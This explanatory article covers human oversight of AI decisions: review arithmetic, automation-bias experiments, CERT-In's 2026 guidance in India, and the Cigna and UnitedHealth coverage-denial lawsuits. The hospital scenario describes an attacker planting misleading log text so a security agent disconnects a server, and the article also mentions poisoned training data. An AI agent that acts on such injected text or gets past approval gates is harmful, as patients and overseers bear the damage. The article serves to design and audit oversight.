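# Human oversight of AI decisions: checking outputs, restricting autonomous actions and keeping audit trails

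## What human oversight of AI decisions consists of

Human oversight of AI decisions is the practice of having a person supervise what an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommends or does. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines it broadly as supervision by at least one natural person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. Banks, hospitals, insurers and public offices all practise some form of oversight, ranging from a clerk signing every output to a manager looking at a monthly chart. For AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools, human judgement is often the main check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

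### Three controls on one loan

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Suppose a woman applies for a loan of 8,000 euros at a bank that uses an AI system to assess applications. The system predicts from her bank statements that she has a 19% chance of default, and recommends refusal. The bank makes the decision when it adopts the recommendation, and executes it when it sends her the letter and records the refusal in her file.

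Output validation happens before the decision. A reviewer is the person who checks an AI output and approves, rejects or changes it before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer might compare the system's recommendation with the applicant's bank statements and find that it counted a one-off payment to a roofer as a monthly expense. An officer who grants the loan against the recommendation is overriding it.

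Permissions restrict which critical actions a system can take autonomously. A critical action is one whose harm would be serious or hard to undo, such as deleting data, paying money or denying care. A bank may well count refusing credit as critical, and can then use an approval gate, which leaves the system unable to send the refusal letter until an officer releases it. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which determines what data a system may read, from action control, which determines what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them.

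An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record of what the AI system did, on what input, and who approved it. It doesn't prevent wrong decisions, but it helps people investigate them later. For example, if a bank uses AI to assess applications and a refused applicant complains, the bank can use the audit trail to establish which statements the system read and whether the officer opened the file before signing. Without that record, the bank can't tell from the signatures whether its officers review refusals or just approve them. CERT-In, India's cyber security agency, asks for output checks, limits on autonomous actions and audit trails in its guidance of May 2026.

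### In the loop, on the loop, and further away

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, an AI output or action takes effect only after a person approves it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the AI system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Many writers use the terms loosely, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test to separate them. A person is in the loop if the process yields nothing without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default and they can redirect it. For example, when a bank officer who oversees AI-generated refusals goes to lunch, the refusals wait unsent if the officer is in the loop but go out if the officer is on the loop.

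A small design change can move a system across this line. Baum and Laux point to the step from level 5 to level 6 on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer acts if a human approves. At level 6, it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. This is only one step on the scale, but it matters to someone whose application a bank is about to refuse. If staff are too busy to review the decision, a level 5 system delays it, while a level 6 system issues the refusal without anyone having read it.

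In a looser form of oversight, people set goals and limits beforehand and review aggregate results afterwards. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists the term "human in command" beside the other two, and it fits this form reasonably well. Baum and Laux treat setting limits and periodic review as further kinds of human on the loop, and they note that neither acts on individual decisions. If the bank's risk committee finds in March that the system refused too many self-employed applicants in February, it can change the settings for April, but the February refusals stand unless someone reopens them.

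Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that human-in-the-loop oversight is the current default, and many expected a move to human-on-the-loop oversight as confidence in the systems grows. Human-on-the-loop oversight is attractive for its scale and efficiency, according to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026).

Either arrangement fails if the person lacks the means to do the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs causal power, meaning an available action that would avert the risk; epistemic access, meaning knowledge that the risk is imminent and of what would mitigate it; self-control; and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the last two as not being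 tired or drunk and wanting to do the work properly.

A loan officer who reviews an AI system's decisions needs authority to override them without asking permission each time. The officer also needs information from outside the system, since someone who sees only the score and the system's own reasons has no basis for disagreeing. Wang and colleagues recommend that reviewers be shown the proposed effects, the checks already run, the remaining uncertainty and the decision required. The officer must also know enough about lending to recognise a bad reason for refusing a loan.

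At 48 seconds per item, the pace in an experiment described below, one person needs 133 hours, or more than three working weeks, to check 10,000 outputs. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that poor working conditions can also reduce motivation and attention. A person on the loop has to intervene between the first visible sign of trouble and the moment the action takes effect. Baum and Laux give emergency braking in an autonomous car as an example where that interval is too short for anyone. Even when it is long enough, people who watch a mostly reliable system for hours lose attention.

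A reviewer who approves everything is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role, arguing that a person whose click the process requires is part of that process. That seems too strict for a conscientious loan officer, whose approval can be both a necessary step and a real check, although Baum and Laux do allow one person to hold both roles. Their distinction is useful mainly because it shifts attention from whether a person was present to whether that person would have changed a wrong outcome.

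### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output too readily and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two kinds of error that result, both known from older research on aviation and monitoring tasks. In the first, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer signs a recommended refusal although the statements on the desk contradict it. In the second, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. For example, an application with a forged payslip is marked low-risk, and an officer who would once have looked at the payslip does not. The second kind is harder for an organisation to notice because nothing on the screen indicates that a decision was needed.

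The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that the bias persists with AI. The participants in this study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), were US residents recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and had to judge whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models make on such tables, so they knew which ones were wrong.

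They varied three conditions at random:

- Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they called a suggestion wrong, while the others only had to call it wrong.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, by finishing in the most accurate tenth.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those carried a wrong suggestion.

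Participants who had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. Agreeing took less effort, because only those who disagreed had to do the extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions this result but omits that the same participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though it did not differ in a regression that controlled for age, sex, attitudes and time spent. Whether the added effort does harm depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a correct suggestion rejected.

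Neither the bonus nor the opening run of good or bad suggestions made a clear difference, but participants' attitudes to AI did. Among the 1,230 participants Beck and colleagues had surveyed a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions.

Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Participants caught 82% of slips such as two confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be caught only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. For a bank, the errors to worry about are probably the equivalent of that last group, in which every number is real but the reasoning is wrong.

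These rates do not apply directly to a loan officer. The participants were crowdworkers without expertise in emissions accounting. They worked through ten items, and errors were far more common than in any system a bank would deploy. Beck and colleagues also had no comparison group that worked without suggestions, so they cannot tell how many misses came from deference to the AI and how many from the difficulty of the tables.

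### The arithmetic of a review step

Two rates describe a reviewer's performance. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer wrongly stops or changes.

If 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer with a detection rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 4% stops 300 of the wrong outputs and lets 200 through. The reviewer also rejects 380 of the 9,500 correct outputs. Of the 9,320 accepted outputs, 2.1% are wrong, compared with 5% without review.

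If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false rejection rate, then the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]. In the table, the false rejection rate stays at 4% while the detection rate falls.

| Detection rate | Wrong outputs let through | Outputs accepted | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 9,220 | 1.1% |
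| 60% | 200 | 9,320 | 2.1% |
| 40% | 300 | 9,420 | 3.2% |
| 20% | 400 | 9,520 | 4.2% |
| 4% | 480 | 9,600 | 5.0% |

In the bottom row, the reviewer rejects wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, so the review achieves nothing, although the bank would still have a signature on every file. At the 31% rate that Beck and colleagues measured for errors of understanding, 3.6% of accepted outputs would be wrong.

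The 380 false rejections matter as much as the 200 misses. If rejected outputs go to a second, careful check, each false rejection causes some delay. If the reviewer's word is final and the only options are to grant or refuse, each one turns a right decision into a wrong one. The bank then makes 580 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if it had no reviewer. The review can still be worth having if the errors it removes are much worse than the ones it adds, but someone has to show that they are. This becomes harder as the AI system improves. With only 100 wrong outputs in 10,000, the same reviewer catches 60 errors and rejects 396 correct outputs.

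Adding a second reviewer helps less than it might appear. Wang and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on how often the second check fails on the cases the first one missed. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, 80 of the 500 errors get past both. But two officers who read the same summary on the same screen will tend to miss the same things. If the second officer misses 80% of the errors the first missed, 160 remain.

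Most organisations will not know what share of errors their reviewers catch, because a missed error leaves no trace at the time. They can estimate it with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs to measure how often reviewers notice them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills" as a way to monitor over-reliance, and these could serve a similar purpose.

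### Selective review and the errors it cannot see

Reviewing every output is expensive, and rushed reviewers miss more errors. Many organisations therefore consider selective review, in which a person checks only some outputs, usually those with low confidence scores or high stakes.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested routing by confidence on a clinical audit task. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is a method for finding the cheapest pattern of human review that meets a required level of reliability. The agent receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and returns one of four verdicts with a confidence percentage. Verdicts at or above a confidence threshold stand, and people review the rest. If c is the share of verdicts that stand, a is their accuracy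 and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest, the overall reliability is ca + (1 − c)h.

The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases. They used half of the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. A system passed only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reached the target of 76%. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

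The explanation is how well each model's stated confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Sonnet 5 scored 0.681 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.601, both weak results on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them but did not measure this, and they acknowledge that these cases may be harder than average. They calculate that the Sonnet 5 arrangement would still pass if reviewers resolved 67.7% of the cases they received, whereas the GPT-5.4 arrangement would need 80.5%. The review percentages also depend on the available thresholds, because cases cannot be divided finely when a system gives only a few distinct confidence values. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a better confidence signal, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because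 its nearest usable threshold overshot the target.

A more basic weakness is that a reviewer, however good, cannot catch a wrong verdict with a high confidence figure, because it is never sent for review. Even in the half of cases where each system's confidence figures were highest, 16.3% to 25.5% of verdicts were wrong, depending on the system. The Gemini models gave confidence figures of 100% on up to 73% of cases, and for Gemini-3.1-Pro the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

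With Sonnet 5, the whole arrangement reached an estimated reliability of 85.6%. In 10,000 cases, about 1,140 wrong verdicts would remain among the 7,040 that nobody reviewed and roughly 300 among the 2,960 that went to review, so nearly four in five of the remaining errors would be in cases no person had seen.

Choosing which outputs people review according to the stakes addresses part of this. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for this choice from expected losses. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of a review and r the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the output without review costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when q is below 1 − r − c/L.

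Suppose a review costs 10 euros and leaves an error 2% of the time, and the system is 95% likely to be right. If a mistake costs 200 euros, the bank does better to accept the output whenever the system's chance of being right is above a cut-off of 93%, so it should accept this one. If a mistake costs 10,000 euros, the cut-off rises to 97.9% and the same output should go to a person. With a less accurate reviewer, who leaves an error in 6% of cases, the cut-off for the 10,000-euro mistake drops to 93.9%, and the bank again does better to accept the output.

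However, the rule needs a trustworthy value for q. If a bank takes q from the system's own stated confidence, it will again miss the errors the system is confident about. To have a person review some of those errors, the bank has to select cases regardless of confidence, for instance by reviewing every refusal above a certain sum and a random sample of all other decisions.

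## CERT-In's 2026 guidance in India

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), part of the ministry of electronics and information technology, handles attacks on the country's computer networks, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). It is not an AI regulator, and India has no general AI statute. Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe frameworks and guidelines that work alongside cyber security and data protection law. These include the AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry released in November 2025.

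CERT-In took up human oversight of AI in response to the risk of cyberattacks. On 26 April 2026 it issued a high-severity advisory called "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks", which concerned the most capable AI models of the day. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) reports the agency's warning that these models could find software flaws on their own, write code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with little human help. By then, Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed the technology industry, and Free Press Journal reported that insiders spoke of "Mythos" jitters. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* notes that CERT-In addressed the advisory to small firms and individual users as well as large organisations.

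The April warning was about attackers using AI. A month later, CERT-In also advised organisations on the AI systems they run themselves.

### The wording of the Blueprint

CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), dated 25 May, runs to 38 pages, most of them about patching, access rights, monitoring and backups. Section 12 covers an organisation's own use of AI in a table of sixteen rows, from keeping an inventory of AI systems to training staff. Row 10 carries the heading "Human Oversight and Decision Governance". Its stated objective is human validation of AI-assisted decisions and accountability for them, and CERT-In lists three measures under it:

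- "Validate AI-generated outputs"
- "Restrict fully autonomous critical actions"
- "Maintain auditability and approval mechanisms"

Row 14 deals separately with AI agents and other systems that work with little human intervention. CERT-In says organisations should define what such a system may do, monitor and log it continuously, and be able to override it and shut it down in an emergency. Earlier in the document, the eighth of twelve defensive principles pairs security automation with human oversight. The measures CERT-In suggests for it include audit trails and "human approval for critical actions".

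The principle is stricter than row 10 because it puts a person in the loop for every critical action. But "restrict" could mean forbid, cap or attach conditions to, and "fully" leaves room for an agent that acts unless somebody objects within thirty seconds. An organisation using such an agent could truthfully tell an auditor that its critical actions are not fully autonomous. The override and shutdown in row 14 apply to a system that is already acting, which puts the person on the loop.

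The passages are consistent if critical actions require approval and everything else requires supervision, which is probably what CERT-In intended. But the approval requirement appears only under security automation. A bank's security team would see that it applies to them, while the lending department might read only row 10 and provide just a veto.

The first measure also has a gap, since CERT-In does not specify how many outputs a person should validate. An insurer could claim to comply whether it reads all of its system's outputs or one in fifty. The objective does make clear that a human does the validating. This is useful because elsewhere in the Blueprint validation usually means a technical test, such as rescanning a server after a patch or checking that a backup restores.

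### Oversight as a security control

Security documents typically deal with bad outputs caused by an attacker. CERT-In lists ways this can happen, including poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system will read. Human approval is meant to stop a manipulated agent before it does damage. The accompanying measures of cleaning inputs, limiting permissions and watching for odd behaviour have the same purpose.

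This suits an agent with access to servers, but it does much less for the loan applicant in the previous section, whose bank's system mistook a one-off payment to a roofer for a monthly expense. Her case involves no intruder and no anomaly for a monitoring tool to flag. The Blueprint does not require the bank to tell her that an AI system was involved, give her reasons or hear an appeal. CERT-In recommends assessing AI systems for bias, fairness and explainability, but a system can pass all those assessments and still misread her bank statements.

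Security teams often test their defences by attacking them. The exercises CERT-In recommends include simulated phishing, in which a security team sends staff a fake malicious email and counts how many fall for it. The Blueprint has no equivalent test for the people who approve AI outputs, although the method would transfer easily. A team could seed the outputs with errors and count how many the reviewers miss.

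The demand for human approval also conflicts with the document's emphasis on speed. CERT-In assumes that attackers now need far less time to exploit a weakness, and it advises security teams to use AI for monitoring and rapid response. Its suggested timetable has organisations set up AI governance between days 8 and 30 and expand security automation between days 31 and 60. Each approval step takes up some of the time that automation is meant to save. In a table row on automated response, CERT-In lists cutting a machine off from the network next to "approval-based automation" but does not say whether the first requires the second.

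CERT-In published its *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026) two weeks after the Blueprint. The guidelines cover software vendors, cloud providers and other technology firms that serve Indian customers. CERT-In asks these suppliers to judge the risk of AI-enabled services by data sensitivity, autonomy, connectivity and impact, and refers them to section 12 of the Blueprint for safeguards such as human oversight. Under the guidelines, Indian organisations may also ask suppliers for audit reports and security evidence. A hospital that buys a security agent therefore has some backing if it asks the vendor to prove that the approval gate cannot be bypassed.

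### The audit guidelines of November

After an October entry in CERT-In's *Advisories* about AI agents that had broken into Indian systems, the agency published guidelines on 4 November for auditing the security of AI in enterprises. They go further towards a graded system of oversight than anything in the Blueprint. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), organisations in every sector must classify each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk. Four factors set the tier:

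- how severe a security incident involving the system would be
- how autonomously the model or agent makes decisions
- how sensitive, extensive and exposed the affected data are
- whether the data could be restored afterwards

Presumably, a chatbot that gives out a hospital's visiting hours would fall in the lowest tier, and an agent that can switch off the hospital's servers would fall in one of the top two.

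Business Standard links a system's tier to the depth, frequency and independence of its audits, the amount of documentation and the level of human oversight. The scheme makes sense only if the tier determines these requirements, so that riskier systems receive closer audits and more human oversight, although the newspaper's wording suggests the reverse. On that reading, an organisation can no longer give all its AI systems the same light supervision and must justify the tier it picks for each.

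Audits at every tier cover nine domains, including governance and accountability, data handling and quality, model risk management, bias and fairness, and explainability. Business Standard quotes CERT-In as saying that AI governance "cannot be addressed solely through ethical principles or conventional cybersecurity controls".

The guidelines also call for organisations to report AI-related security incidents to CERT-In within six hours, keep logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of all AI components. Synchronisation matters for human oversight because, if the approval system's clock runs two minutes ahead of the agent's, an investigator cannot tell whether the reviewer approved an action before or after it happened.

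The retention period is probably better suited to investigating a break-in than to handling an individual's complaint. An organisation that keeps its logs for only 180 days can delete the record of a 10 January decision on 9 July. Someone who learns in August that an AI system influenced that decision would then have no record to inspect. Organisations can keep records longer, and for decisions about people it would be sensible to keep them for as long as those people can complain.

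The standard for systems in the high and critical tiers is not relaxed for small firms, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). This is reasonable, since a faulty agent can harm a patient just as badly when a start-up built it, but small firms will find it harder to afford. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 of them, so a firm whose agent may need approval at any hour needs nearly five people to keep one post filled. A large bank already has a night shift, but a start-up with twelve staff would have to pay another firm to handle approvals or block the agent from taking critical actions outside office hours.

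### Legal force

CERT-In writes that organisations "are encouraged to implement" the Blueprint in a risk-informed manner, and the law firm JSA (2026) describes its contents as recommendations. The Blueprint cites no statutory provision requiring anyone to validate an AI output or restrict an agent.

Incident reporting, by contrast, is mandatory. In its June guidelines, CERT-In traces the six-hour deadline to directions it issued in April 2022 under section 70B of the Information Technology Act. A hospital under attack must therefore tell CERT-In within six hours of noticing, but CERT-In only encourages it to have a person approve its security agent's actions in the meantime.

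It is less clear whether the November guidelines are binding. Business Standard describes what firms "must" do, but according to Hindustan Times, the document does not state its legal basis, when it takes effect or any consequence for ignoring it. A company therefore can't tell whether a missing risk tier would break the law or only count against it in an audit.

Several law firms nevertheless advise clients against treating CERT-In's texts as optional. In its discussion of the April advisory, Khaitan & Co (2026) calls such advisories de facto compliance benchmarks. The firm reports that CERT-In has previously required organisations to show, in enforcement-related settings, that they had followed the relevant advisories. It also points to draft changes to the rules for online intermediaries that contemplate compliance with official advisories and clarifications. Section 70B also allows CERT-In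 to demand information from companies, data centres and service providers and issue directions to them (AZB & Partners, 2025).

The law firms' prediction is plausible, even though they sell compliance advice and have some reason to make non-binding guidance sound binding. After a serious incident, CERT-In could ask a company how it restricted its agents, and a company that had ignored a published recommendation on that subject would struggle to call its precautions reasonable. But row 10 is worded so generally that a company could most easily show compliance with a policy document and a file of approvals, neither of which shows whether the people who approved would have noticed a mistake.

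### What the wording leaves open

CERT-In never defines a critical action. Its guidelines for suppliers do define a critical vulnerability, as one that scores 9.0 to 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard ten-point scale. There is now a critical tier for AI systems too, but a system's tier doesn't show how serious each of its actions is. A system in the critical tier performs many trivial actions, such as opening a support ticket, while a scheduling assistant, which might be in the lowest tier, could cancel a week of chemotherapy appointments.

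Elsewhere in the Blueprint, under a principle on proportionality, CERT-In calls for enhanced protection of critical systems, privileged accounts, and the controls of cloud services and industrial equipment. A security team could start by treating every action on those as critical, which would cover shutting down a server but not refusing an insurance claim. The November factors help more, because autonomy and the possibility of recovery both affect how much harm an unapproved action can do. In Business Standard's account, however, recovery means recovery of data. A hospital server may come back with every file intact after three hours offline, but a patient may have missed a dose in that time.

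The guidance also sets no detection rate for reviewers and no limit on their workload. An analyst who approves 300 proposals in an eight-hour shift has an average of at most 96 seconds for each, yet she satisfies row 10 as well as a colleague who has 15 to consider. In the Blueprint's governance section, CERT-In suggests reporting on vulnerabilities, response times, exposure trends and monitoring coverage. A board that follows this advice will learn how quickly its staff fix vulnerabilities, but not how often they stop a wrong AI output.

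One reply is that guidance for every sector can't set a single detection rate, because the right rate depends on how much harm a missed error does, and that varies enormously between the power stations and online shops CERT-In is writing for. A fixed figure would also encourage cheating. Participants in the experiment on emissions tables caught slips far more often than errors of understanding, so an organisation could meet an 80% target by planting only slips in its tests.

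This is a good argument against a single national number. It doesn't explain why the guidance has no numbers at all, because in the same document CERT-In gives indicative deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities, and these apply to every sector:

| Finding | Indicative deadline |
|---|---|
| Flaw under active exploitation, in internet-facing and most valuable systems | 12 hours where feasible |
| Critical flaw exposed to the outside | 1 day |
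| Flaw under active exploitation, in internal systems | 1 day, unless other documented controls compensate |
| Critical flaw in high-value internal systems | 3 days |
| High-severity flaw | 5 days, according to risk |

The deadlines are risk-based and allow exceptions, but an auditor can still measure compliance with them. CERT-In could treat oversight similarly without choosing the figures itself. It could ask each organisation to list its critical actions, set its own minimum detection rate and maximum workload, test its reviewers against both limits and document the reasons for any shortfall. An online shop and a power station would set different figures, and an auditor could check each organisation against its own.

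### Disconnecting a hospital server

Suppose a hospital's AI security agent detects a server rewriting thousands of files at 2 a.m., a common sign of ransomware, which encrypts data so that criminals can demand payment. The agent proposes disconnecting the server. If it is ransomware, every minute of delay gives the attacker more time to encrypt files and reach other machines. But a backup job scheduled for the wrong night can produce the same pattern, and disconnecting the server could leave six wards without their medication charts.

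An attacker who cannot get into the server could plant misleading text in a log that the agent reads, to make the hospital's own defence take the charts offline. The reviewer therefore needs evidence that did not pass through the agent.

Row 10 gives the hospital three phrases to work with. Each can become a control that an outsider is able to check:

| Measure in row 10 | Control at the hospital | What an auditor checks |
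|---|---|---|
| Validate AI-generated outputs | The night analyst looks at the server's own activity records, which the agent cannot edit, and phones a ward that depends on the server | Whether the records of twenty past approvals show that the analyst opened the evidence first; how analysts did in tests with false proposals |
| Restrict fully autonomous critical actions | The agent may disconnect office laptops by itself, but its account has no permission to disconnect any server on a list signed by the medical director | Whether the attempt fails when the auditor uses the agent's account on a listed server in a test environment |
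| Maintain auditability and approval mechanisms | Two named people on call can approve, and the system stores who approved, when and on what evidence | Whether every disconnection of a listed server in the past 180 days has an approval with an earlier time |

The list in the middle row is the hospital's definition of a critical action. A clinician should sign it, because the security team may not know which server holds the medication charts.

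The hospital must also decide what happens if nobody answers. It could let the agent take narrower steps without approval, such as blocking the server's internet traffic and disabling the account that is rewriting the files, while the wards keep their access. This fits the Blueprint, because CERT-In lists credential revocation and network containment among its measures for handling incidents. The hospital should also decide in advance whether the server stays connected or goes offline after ten minutes without a reply. Either choice is defensible, but staff should have it in writing and rehearse it at night, when the delay will be longest.

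None of this shows that the approval gate does more good than harm. Suppose 70% of the agent's proposals to disconnect this server concern real attacks. The hospital rates the harm of a needless disconnection at 10 points, the harm of waiting for the analyst during a real attack at 2, and the further harm if the analyst rejects the proposal and a real attack continues at 50. Disconnecting during a real attack also disrupts care, but the hospital accepts that disruption with or without the gate, so it can be left out of the comparison.

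An agent that acts alone causes an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points of harm per proposal, all from false alarms. With an analyst who never errs, the only harm comes from waiting, which averages 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points. The reviewer from the previous section detects 60% of false alarms and wrongly rejects 4% of correct proposals. The false alarms this reviewer approves add 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.2 points, and the real attacks dismissed as false alarms add 0.7 × 0.04 × 50 = 1.4. Including the harm from waiting, the total is 4 points, so the hospital would be safer without the gate. An analyst who detects 90% of false alarms and wrongly rejects 1% of correct proposals brings the total down to about 2.1 points, which is less harm than the agent causes alone.

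Both hospitals would satisfy row 10. In this example, cutting the false rejection rate from 4% to 1% helps exactly as much as raising the detection rate from 60% to 95%. Telling analysts to be sceptical of the agent could make matters worse if it leads them to dismiss real attacks.

The hospital can estimate both rates with drills, using seeded false alarms for one and simulated attacks for the other, but it will need more than a handful. If an analyst catches 12 of 20 false alarms, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. An analyst with a 4% false rejection rate would get through 20 simulated attacks without a mistake 44% of the time. An auditor should therefore ask how many drills each percentage is based on, and smaller hospitals may have to pool their results.

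## Insurance denials and credit scores: when a human signature counts as a decision

An approval log of the kind CERT-In recommends shows that a person approved something, but that person may not have made the decision. Courts in the United States and the European Union have had to distinguish between approving and deciding in disputes over health insurance and credit.

### Cigna's batch denials

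American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but in many states one of their doctors has to review the claim first. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people, had organised these reviews.

Cigna kept a list, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), that matched tests and procedures with the diagnoses for which it would cover them. When a claim's pairing was not on the list, the software denied payment and sent the denial to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff. According to former employees, medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

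Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Three medical directors issued at least 264,000 of them, and the busiest issued 121,000. That is about 40 hours of work at the average pace, but spending one minute on each denial would have taken her about 2,000 hours, more than a working year.

Cigna worked this way to save money. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse screening the claim and a doctor reviewing it, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. Many of the claims on the PxDx list were worth no more than that, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than an ordinary review can cost. If Cigna had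 to review such claims properly, it would probably go back to paying most of them.

The speed doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it cheaply identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. The codes may well be enough to decide some claims, but others require the patient's file. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so most mistakes of this kind would never have been discovered.

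Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that PxDx reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether the patient receives care. It has publicly described PxDx as simple sorting technology, not AI. In its answer to a lawsuit over the system, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. That admission matters more than whether PxDx is called AI or an algorithm, because a lookup table can replace a doctor's judgement as completely as a neural network can.

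### A doctor who only pushes the button

Six patients brought that lawsuit, which began in July 2023. They say their plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because doctors used PxDx to issue the denials.

On 31 March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that Cigna could not read the plan as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

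At this stage of a case the judge has to take the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way, and Cigna denies that they did. The ruling does settle, for this case at least, that putting a doctor at the end of an automated process does not by itself make the outcome the doctor's decision.

Three of the six patients dropped out of the case because of Cigna's records. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but had no evidence. The other three are still pursuing claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California gave them until 15 October 2026 to ask to represent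 a wider class of patients, and gives Cigna until 23 December to oppose this.

### nH Predict and the freedom to disagree

A reviewer can also read the whole file and still have little freedom to depart from the software. This is part of the allegation against UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary naviHealth built the tool nH Predict. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and projects how many days of care the patient should need. NaviHealth uses it for people in skilled nursing facilities, where many older patients recover after a hospital stay.

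Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other patients or their heirs sued in November 2023. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that medical records show the fractures, that his side appealed, and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies liability and nearly all the other allegations.

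Much of what people repeat about the case is still unproven:

| Statement | Where it comes from | Standing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict decided coverage in place of doctors | The lawsuit | UnitedHealth denies it, and the court has not ruled on it |
| Patients won about 90% of appeals, but only about 0.2% appealed | The lawsuit | An allegation |
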